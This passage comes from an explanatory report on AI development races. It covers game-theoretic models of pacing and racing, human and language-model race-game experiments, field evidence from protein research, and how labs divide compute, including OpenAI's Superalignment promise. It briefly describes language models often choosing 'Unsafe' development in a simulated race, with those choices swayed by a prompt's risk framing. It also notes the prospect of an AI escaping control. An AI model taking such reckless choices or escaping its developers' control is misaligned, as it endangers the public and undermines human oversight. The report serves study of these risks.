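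Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate a and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate b. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of a − b per year. If both pace, meaning their capabilities rise exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at g × (a − b). Racing therefore adds (1 − g) × (a − b) to the growth rate, but it also brings the hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster.

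When the hazard above the threshold is constant, there is a simple formula for what each course is worth to a firm. A profit that grows forever is worth its present size divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, because a profit that may never arrive is worth less, just as a late one is. With a discount rate r and a hazard h, the values per dollar of current profit are:

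- pacing: 1 ÷ (r − g × (a − b))
- racing: 1 ÷ (r + h − (a − b))

If two firms start level at the threshold, pacing leaves both at least as well off when h is at least (1 − g) × (a − b).

If g and a are both 0.5 and b is 0.3, then a − b is 0.2, and the firms prefer pacing together once the hazard reaches 0.1 a year, or about a 10% chance of disaster in each year of racing. The table also uses a discount rate of 25% and a current profit of $1 billion a year for each firm.

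| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in a year | Value of a firm if both race | Value of a firm if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | $10.0 billion | $6.7 billion | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 14% | $5.0 billion | $6.7 billion | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 26% | $2.9 billion | $6.7 billion | Only pacing |

In the first row, no promise to pace can last. A firm that goes at full speed earns at least the racing value whatever its rival does, because a slower rival raises the firm's profits without changing the danger. In the last row, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing but may still race.

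### Why firms that prefer to pace may still race

Both firms start to prefer pacing at the same hazard at which it becomes possible, 0.1 in the example. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches (1 − g) × a, which is 0.25. The two thresholds differ because a firm loses much less when both slow down than when it slows down alone.

When both firms drop from full speed to half speed, each loses 25 points of yearly growth by slowing its own progress and gets 15 back because its rival has slowed too, for a net loss of 10 points. A firm that slows down alone loses all 25. If the two firms are level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival still goes above the threshold. Only a firm with a lead can reduce the danger alone, by waiting at the threshold while its rival catches up, and this is worth the lost growth only if the hazard is above 0.25.

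Between 0.1 and 0.25, the firms are therefore in an assurance game, like the pizza shop owners who had to pay $100 for the harm their riders did. It can help if each firm paces but threatens to race forever once either one races. The threat is credible because mutual racing is also an equilibrium in this range, and it deters racing because mutual racing is worth less to each firm than mutual pacing.

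Fudenberg and Koh also describe a more forgiving arrangement that doesn't require firms to remember past behaviour. The firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits near the threshold, and from then on the two rise together. The leader will give up its lead only if it expects the other firm to stop racing once they are level. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down when its rival never does ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep a leader racing if it expects its rival never to slow down.

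A follower's refusal to slow down, such as Mistral's, does no harm in this arrangement as long as the follower is below the threshold.

Firms can also get so far ahead of safety that they would no longer choose to slow down. If the two firms are level but already above the threshold, they would have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. With a hazard of 0.15, they would pause if the threshold was going to reach them within about 15 months, and otherwise race forever. With a hazard of 0.2, they would pause for up to about two years.

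Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the upper from 0.25 to 0.1. A hazard of 0.15 then moves from the middle range to the range where only pacing is an equilibrium. This result partly depends on assuming that the danger jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the danger starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can exist even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop.

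The best outcome for the firms isn't always safe, either. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing, spend time above the threshold, and still expect to earn more than they would by pacing. When they weigh a disaster, the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also counted everyone else's losses, they would pace at lower levels of danger.

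The most doubtful assumption is probably that the threshold rises by itself, at a speed both firms know. Some safety research needs access to the strongest models, so a long pause might slow that research. Companies also disagree about where the threshold is. A firm that thinks it is far below the threshold has no reason to slow down, and its rival could easily mistake its optimism for cheating.

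### Progress that rivals cannot see

A company's internal models are usually stronger than those it has released. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn about each other's models only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly switches to full speed can therefore build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing too.

In the worked example with a hazard of 0.15, pacing can last if each firm would react to its rival racing ahead within about two years and four months. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the level at which the firms begin to prefer pacing, the limit is about five months. Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer to slow down. Once the hazard reaches 0.25, pacing can last regardless of the delay, because a firm would not gain by racing ahead even if its rival never reacted.

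The paper suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their unreleased progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. This would make an agreement to slow down easier to keep, but wouldn't guarantee one. If the firms start out even, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how soon each sees the other's progress, because neither can lower the danger by slowing down alone.

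Faster news about a rival isn't always helpful. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot resume development once they stop. In their model, the danger comes from development itself, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, their capability has a ceiling, but it is higher than a single firm would choose. In one example, a firm whose rival has made no progress stops when the hazard reaches about 0.43, while two close rivals may continue until it reaches 0.8.

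If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because the firm that stops first lets its rival pull further ahead and faces the danger from the rival's work until the rival finds out. When firms learn of a stop quickly enough and trust each other to be rational, every equilibrium ends in a stop, though each firm would still rather stop second.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop on the same date. When news travels faster, a firm loses less by stopping first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also loses less by racing past the common date until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

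In a numerical example, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If time is measured in years, stopping together and racing forever are both possible equilibria when news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. When it takes between 7 and 28 months, racing forever is the only equilibrium. Below about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two firms that are willing to stop become less likely to race forever. Better monitoring that cuts the average delay from three years to one could therefore destroy an agreement to stop, while cutting it further to three months would make an agreement possible again. The firms consider stopping despite such low trust only because the danger in this example is extreme, with a 63% chance of disaster in every year of racing.

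### Does knowing about rivals make the race more dangerous?

The claim that hidden progress makes pacing harder is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other. The two seem to conflict, but they concern different kinds of knowledge, which teams can use in different ways.

In the one-shot model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once how careful to be. A team that finds a rival close behind takes fewer precautions, and it cannot offer to be more careful in return for the rival's restraint, because neither will choose again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms know from the start that neither is ahead, and each later learns whether the other has kept to the agreed speed. This makes secretly speeding up less profitable, because the rival can respond while the lead is still small.

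Even in one-shot races, the effect can go in either direction, because rivals who discover they are far apart compete less, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out.

The same disclosure can provide both kinds of knowledge. A new benchmark score shows a competitor how far behind it is, and a series of scores shows how fast the leader is moving. If developers have no agreement and don't intend to make one, publishing more about unreleased models may mainly show close followers that cutting corners is worthwhile. If developers are trying to keep to an agreed speed, the same information helps them check on each other. An outside evaluator could perhaps provide only the useful part, by reporting whether a company was keeping to that speed without revealing how strong its unreleased models were.

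### What a month of delay is worth

The three labs in Gan's model cannot respond to each other in this way because each chooses its research share only once. In the main scenario, they race through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

These numbers are for a scenario based on a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. Gan assumed most of the other inputs, including that computing power doubles every six months and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the rise in capability. At full speed, that half takes only about three months.

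Delay makes the labs safer because they learn from safety research while they wait. A year of safety research at the usual rate, using 5% of computing power, cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. But delay also means more months spent with a dangerous model. Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the "value of a month" and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A value of 1% means that the extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

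Under the common rule, labs keep slowing down until the value of a month falls to 0.25%, their monthly discount rate. Racing labs stop slowing down when it is still 8.3%, about 33 times as high. That higher figure has three parts:

- 0.25 points come from the discount rate, because each lab would rather have its reward sooner.
- 0.5 points come from the externality. A catastrophe would destroy the stakes of all three labs, and each counts only its own.
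- 7.5 points come from the contest, because a delay also lowers a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize.

Gan fitted the contest to a research share of 50%, so the 7.5 points are what remains after the other two parts, not an independent measurement of competition. One can still ask whether such a strong contest is plausible. It implies that a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level, which is an advantage but far from a winner-takes-all race.

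A lab would devote 0.33% of its computing power to capability research if it faced only the externality, 3.1% if it faced only the contest, and 50% if it faced both.

The common rule nearly bans capability research, since it allows labs to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on it. They still finish in 69 months because total computing power grows so quickly. Governments might not accept such a long delay. If the rule could postpone the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best version would allow 7.7% and leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

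### More safety research without a speed limit

Each lab in the main scenario uses 5% of its computing power for safety. If a regulator raised this to 25% for every lab but left them free to race, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The labs would respond by taking computing power away from customers and using all of the other 75% of their computing power for capability research. Adding a common rule on capability research to the 25% safety share would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

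Gan's assumptions about safety research also limit the gain. Half of the labs' usual learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns, so spending five times as much on safety makes the labs learn only about 62% faster. If safety research responded more strongly to extra resources, a rule on safety spending alone would help more.

The results also depend on how dangerous the period is. In a second scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, racing labs stop slowing down when the value of a month is 1.7%, about seven times the figure for the common rule. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the first scenario.

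If racing carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, impatience and the externality alone would push labs beyond a research share of 50%, and a contest would not be needed to explain their speed. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give medians of 5% to 10%. Those answers are about AI development in general, and an 18-month race would presumably be more dangerous. Still, someone who accepts the low survey figures even for a fast race has less reason to blame the contest.

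The model also produces no race at a 50% research share if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so getting through them quickly avoids more of it. In the extreme case where labs learn nothing about safety while they wait, delay only adds to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The case for pacing in both models therefore depends on whether people can use the extra time to make AI safer.

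### One laboratory slowing down alone

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk, but by much less than a rule for all three would. The next table shows Gan's results when one lab limits its capability research and the other two adjust. Without any limit, all three spend 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Limit on capability research | The two rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe if one lab accepts the limit | Chance if all three do |
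|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each row, one careful lab achieves between 27% and 30% of what the common rule would. In the first row this is still a large improvement, from 75% to 57%, but the careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. A company with investors could hardly make that choice, however worried its leaders were.

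The rivals slow down here because the careful lab has almost dropped out of the contest, which leaves less competition for a very large prize. If the prize were smaller compared with what each lab would have anyway, modest restraint by the careful lab could lead its rivals to speed up.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. This follows from the assumption that labs choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm also has to expect that its rival will start racing if it breaks a pledge, and that can be enough to deter the firm from breaking it.

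As a rough comparison, a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months is an average hazard of about 0.92 a year. If safety improved at half the speed of full development, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could keep to a pledge at that hazard unless racing together would multiply their profits by more than six every year. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average hazard is about 0.19, and the pledge would fail if racing raised profits by more than about 47% a year. A pledge is therefore much more likely to hold among companies convinced that the danger is very high. This comparison uses an average hazard, but the danger Gan describes comes mostly near the end, when companies would have the strongest reason to stop.

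### Publishing every finding

Gan also considers labs that publish all their capability findings immediately. All three then work from the same frontier, so no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears. The externality also disappears, because when one lab does more research, it adds a third as much to both everyone's progress and the danger as if all three had done so. Each lab therefore weighs the benefit of speed against the danger in the same proportion as under the common rule, and the labs slow down to an average research share of 0.06%.

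Gan gives several reasons why real open releases are far from this ideal. They often come months after the discovery, which gives the publishing lab a head start. Labs keep some research private, and would gain from doing more of it in secret. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. In addition, an open-weight model lets other developers use the result of training but doesn't necessarily show them how to repeat the training.

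The result assumes that labs publish and doesn't explain why they would. The leader has the most to lose, because it would immediately give up its advantage. The model also includes only the danger that labs lose control of AI and omits the misuse of downloaded models, so it is not a general argument for open-weight releases. It does show that sharing can slow a race if it is so complete that nobody can gain from being first.

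### The White House accord

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects that it won't slow the race, because a lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety work. The fall in risk from 75% to 53.6% in the main scenario gives an idea of how much that work could help, although the accord doesn't require companies to use 25% of their computing power for safety.

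Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would still leave each company free to choose its speed. A binding agreement to limit speed may break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back research. The signatories' plan to meet regularly about safety standards may already raise similar concerns. Gan thinks the law should treat agreements about the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

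The model cannot show how well the audits would work as monitoring, and its labs cannot respond to what auditors find, whereas real companies could. If auditors told the other signatories when a company was secretly speeding up, that would shorten the delay that makes pacing fragile in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so for now it does little to help them check each other's speed.

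## Experiments and field evidence on rivalry and cutting corners

Race models depend on assumptions about how people respond to a rival. Researchers have tested these assumptions by watching paid volunteers play simple games and by studying scientists who race to publish first.

### A race game for pairs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them to play rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also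 earned a few points in each round, and choosing Unsafe earned them 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did.

Unsafe choices could lead to a setback, in which a winning or tied player lost everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

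The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 109 points |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 103 points |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 99 points |

With a maximum of 60% or 90%, two players who are always careful do far better than two who never are. But a player whose rival is always careful can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once. With a maximum of 10%, two reckless players do no worse on average than two careful ones, so that version is hardly a dilemma.

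### What the players did

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions from the second round on. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

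Players chose Unsafe somewhat more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%. But the researchers added the 10% version after seeing their first results, and recruited players for the three versions on different dates. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version, so the difference may partly reflect who took part. The difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

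The results that support the idea of a race come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed in advance to testing. Fernández Domingos and Han examined 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with a coefficient of about 0.6 (p = 0.002). That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

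The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice and not significant (p = 0.113) otherwise. It also applied only when both players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

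Imitation therefore deserves more weight than position, but neither result is strong. The researchers also preregistered a different type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others overall. In that analysis, both the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and the player's position (p = 0.064) narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also acknowledge that the patterns don't prove cause and effect. A player who is determined to take risks may provoke the rival into doing the same, and will then seem to be following the rival's example.

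A more basic limitation is that every player had a rival, so the game cannot show how carefully the same people would have worked alone. Without that comparison, it cannot show whether competition made them less careful. The Unsafe option also paid more in every round, so players had a reason to choose it even without a race.

The risk in the game was also private, since a careless winner lost only their own money. Sharing the danger, as AI companies would in a catastrophe, could make players more careful, because most people dislike harming others. It could also make them race harder to stop a reckless rival from winning, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Nobody has yet run this experiment with people who share the danger.

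### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and the human players had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time.

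Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. A simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population predicts similar rates, 99% and 2%. People responded far less to the risk.

Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, partly because a model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. When they checked this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, also raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because a sentence in the prompt can change the rates this much, they are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it helped to run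 a real company.

Some races had three to five players, but these were small pilots, and adding players also changed the payoffs. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, so the rate did not rise steadily with the number of rivals.

The team, which includes Fernández Domingos and Han, also reanalysed the human data and got almost exactly the original coefficients. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but only a new experiment could show whether other people would behave the same way.

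### Games with and without competition

An older experiment did include people without a rival. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), students saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue. They could uncover one tile a second and had to guess which colour was more common. Some students gained a point for each correct guess and lost one for each wrong guess. Others competed against the recorded performance of an earlier player and got nothing for a grid if that player had already guessed it correctly.

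The students who could lose out to a faster rival uncovered fewer tiles and guessed less accurately. Those without a rival also had a reason to hurry, because they had only 20 minutes and could earn more by getting through more grids. The students with a rival had no such time limit but still guessed with less information.

Competition might have made up for this by getting people to work harder. To test this, Tiokhin and Derex made some students solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. They found no evidence that competing made students solve them faster, though the result was inconclusive.

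A single game may not show much, because small changes in design can change the result. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, half of them to versions without competition. About half of the designs tested whether people would cheat or deceive, and most of the others measured generosity or gifts to charity.

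Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person facing competition would behave better than a randomly chosen person not facing it about 48% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The harm was not statistically significant in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

One of the 45 designs produced clear evidence that competition improved behaviour, while four produced clear evidence of harm. The results varied much more than chance alone would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in about three out of ten designs like these. These results are a good reason not to assume that rivalry always makes people behave worse, but they don't show rivalry making a product safer. A manager can also cut a test short without feeling dishonest, so experiments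 on cheating may not predict how rivalry affects safety work.

### Rushed protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used evidence from real careers in structural biology to test whether competition lowers the quality of research. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores every structure on objective measures of quality. One measure is resolution, the fineness of detail in the experimental data. The study used 20,434 of these structures.

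Hill and Stein could not observe how much each team feared a rival, so they estimated how attractive each protein was. They used facts known in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Teams working on the attractive proteins were in a race with another team about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for the unattractive ones. They finished about two and a half months sooner, on projects that otherwise took about 1.8 years from data collection. Their structures were also 0.7 standard deviations worse, enough to move an average structure into roughly the bottom quarter. The same lead scientist tended to do worse work on the more attractive proteins, so the difference isn't explained entirely by careless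 scientists choosing popular topics.

Attractive proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other teams, so they had less to lose if someone else finished first. The two kinds of team did equally good work on unattractive proteins. Quality fell in both on more attractive proteins, but much more steeply among the teams that competed to publish. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein consider a conservative estimate of the effect of competition.

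This is the strongest field evidence of the effect, although the teams differed in other ways. The genomics groups had more people per project and worked on somewhat smaller proteins, but adjusting for protein size hardly changed the result. They also finished about a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely wrote papers, so less competition did not mean slower work overall.

In a more direct comparison, structures that had actually been in a race were about as good as others of similar size. Hill and Stein reply that teams respond to the fear of a rival, which recorded races measure poorly because a worried team may turn out to have had no competitor. They therefore also compared structures of human proteins, which attract more competition, with those of other species. The human structures were about 0.2 standard deviations worse, but this shows an effect of competition only if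 nothing else about human proteins lowers the quality of their structures.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that another team was probably working on the same thing expected to submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that nobody else was. The first group planned only slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six kinds of check. Rivalry may therefore shorten a project by a third without removing most of its checks, although some scientists may have been unwilling to admit that they would skip any. A survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields gave broadly similar results.

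Scientists hurry to publish first even though those who come second keep most of the reward. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication got 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals.

### What carries over to AI companies

Hill and Stein expect similar effects in fields where competitors agree on which projects are valuable and lose a lot by coming second, and where quality depends on steady effort. AI companies meet the first two conditions, because they all want stronger general models and can lose customers by falling behind.

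Steady effort matters more to the quality of some kinds of safety work than others. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is much like refining a protein structure, since a team that stops a month early will probably miss something. Finding a way to control an AI more capable than people may depend more on new ideas, so the effect of losing a month is harder to predict. The evidence therefore applies best to companies that shorten their tests before a release.

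Rivalry could reduce safety at AI companies more than it reduces quality in biology, because safety is harder to measure. Anyone can look up the resolution of a protein structure, yet teams in a hurry still produce structures with worse resolution. There is no comparable score for how likely a company is to lose control of its next model, so outsiders would find it harder to notice a decline in safety.

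But an AI company differs from a volunteer playing for £2 or a small group of biologists. Its safety staff can object to a rushed release and its lawyers may worry about being sued, while its investors may press it to move faster than any of its researchers would choose. None of these studies can show which influence is stronger, so their numbers are not estimates of how much AI companies cut back on safety.

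Mistakes in AI may also be harder to undo. Later teams recovered about 75% of the quality lost to rushed protein work, usually by redoing the experiment from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI company can correct many faults in its next model, but it would be too late to run a skipped test after an AI had escaped the company's control.

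## How developers divide compute, staff and time

An AI company has to divide its computing power, its researchers' time and the weeks before a release among serving customers, developing its next model and safety work. This division is better evidence of its priorities than a mission statement, but companies publish little about it, and their reasons are even harder to find out. In a few cases, employees or the company itself have named a rival as the reason for a decision. In most cases, outsiders can see at best that safety work received few resources and have to guess why.

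### Computing power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion, more than its revenue of $4.5 billion, and most of that spending went to research and training rather than serving customers. A company that spends more on computing than it earns is investing in future sales. This is consistent with a race, but a fast-growing company with no rivals might do the same.

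Competition can change how a company divides its chips both when it loses customers and when it gains them. Imagine a company with 100,000 chips, of which 50,000 serve customers, 45,000 do capability research and 5,000 do safety research. If a rival releases a better model, some customers leave and perhaps 10,000 chips become free. The company could give them to its safety researchers, but it loses more customers every month it stays behind, so it will probably use them to finish its next model sooner. If the company's own model is the more popular one and customers need 60,000 chips, the extra 10,000 have to come from research, where safety experiments are easy to postpone because no customer will notice.

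Safety's share of computing power can also fall without the safety team losing any chips. If a company uses 5% of its computing power for safety, then doubles the total and uses all the new chips for customers and capability research, safety's share drops to 2.5%.

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how it divides its own compute. It tracked compute for only one week, from 13 to 20 July, so a single large training run could dominate the sample. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the compute share doesn't show the company's whole effort on safety. This caution is reasonable, since a researcher can spend months investigating why a model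 lied and use few chips.

Anthropic also expects to divide its resources differently if it and its rivals coordinate to slow frontier AI development. This is a forecast, and the company's chief executive campaigns for such coordination, so it is weaker evidence than an actual change would be.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

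*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, all of whom said that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, but the company's leaders routinely rejected such requests from Superalignment. The team did publish some research, including a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

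Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the *New Yorker* in April 2026 (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). According to a summary by Tech Brew, they reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. OpenAI later told US senators that the commitment was to AI safety over a multi-year period, which would let it count compute used by other safety teams. On the loosest reading, OpenAI had until 2027 to fulfil the promise, though it would have been odd to disband the team before then.

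Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of its total, because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. If OpenAI had secured about 0.2 gigawatts by July 2023, a fifth of that would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of its capacity at the end of 2025. If the promise meant 5% a year, the share would be about 0.5%. Both shares would be larger if "secured" included contracts for chips that had not yet arrived.

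The reports are good evidence that OpenAI gave the team far less than the public had reason to expect, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and rivals gave OpenAI a strong reason to put products first. But Kahn's sources don't describe OpenAI refusing a request because of a particular rival. Five of them said access got worse after the failed attempt to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

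After Leike's criticism, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that in its safety work OpenAI would put more weight on testing the models it was building than on theories about how to control future ones. Someone who agrees with them could defend closing Superalignment, but not making the original promise.

### Work that counts as both

Nobody can look up what share of a company's resources goes to safety, partly because much research serves both safety and product development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They meant it as a step towards safe AI. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions, and in 2022 it found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100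 times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success.

Safety tests can help capability research. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on problems from its own research, its managers also learned how useful the model would be as a research assistant.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose counting compute as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They want outsiders to be able to verify that a company has slowed down, and a looser rule would let the company continue capability research under another name.

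The safety share of compute that a company reports can depend heavily on how it counts work that helps both safety and capability. If a company uses 70% of its research compute purely for capability, 10% purely for safety, and 20% for work that helps both, it could honestly report a safety share of 10% or 30%, as long as it explained its counting rule.

An auditor could check a company's classification against its records. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every use of their chips, publish the totals about every two weeks, and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the companies classified as unrelated to capability. They think extra precautions could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. In their invented example of a company that is not slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capability research and 4% to other research. If the error is 6% of all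 compute, the audit could easily confirm a cut in capability research from 64% to 20%. It would be much less useful for enforcing a minimum for safety research, because the error would be larger than the 4% spent on all other research.

OpenAI automatically monitors its internal coding agents. This monitoring is safety work, and it takes more compute as the company uses more agents. A company could therefore report rising safety compute for years without doing any more research on how to control stronger models.

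### Staff

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff their safety research teams had. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for its product-safety team. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, including interpretability and automating alignment research. Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes, and the published table has no answer from Google DeepMind. A named team could be any size, so the answers show that these companies have organised safety work but not how much of it they do.

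Companies have an innocent reason not to publish how many safety staff they employ, since recruiters at rival companies could use the figures. A company would also want to withhold them if its safety team were embarrassingly small.

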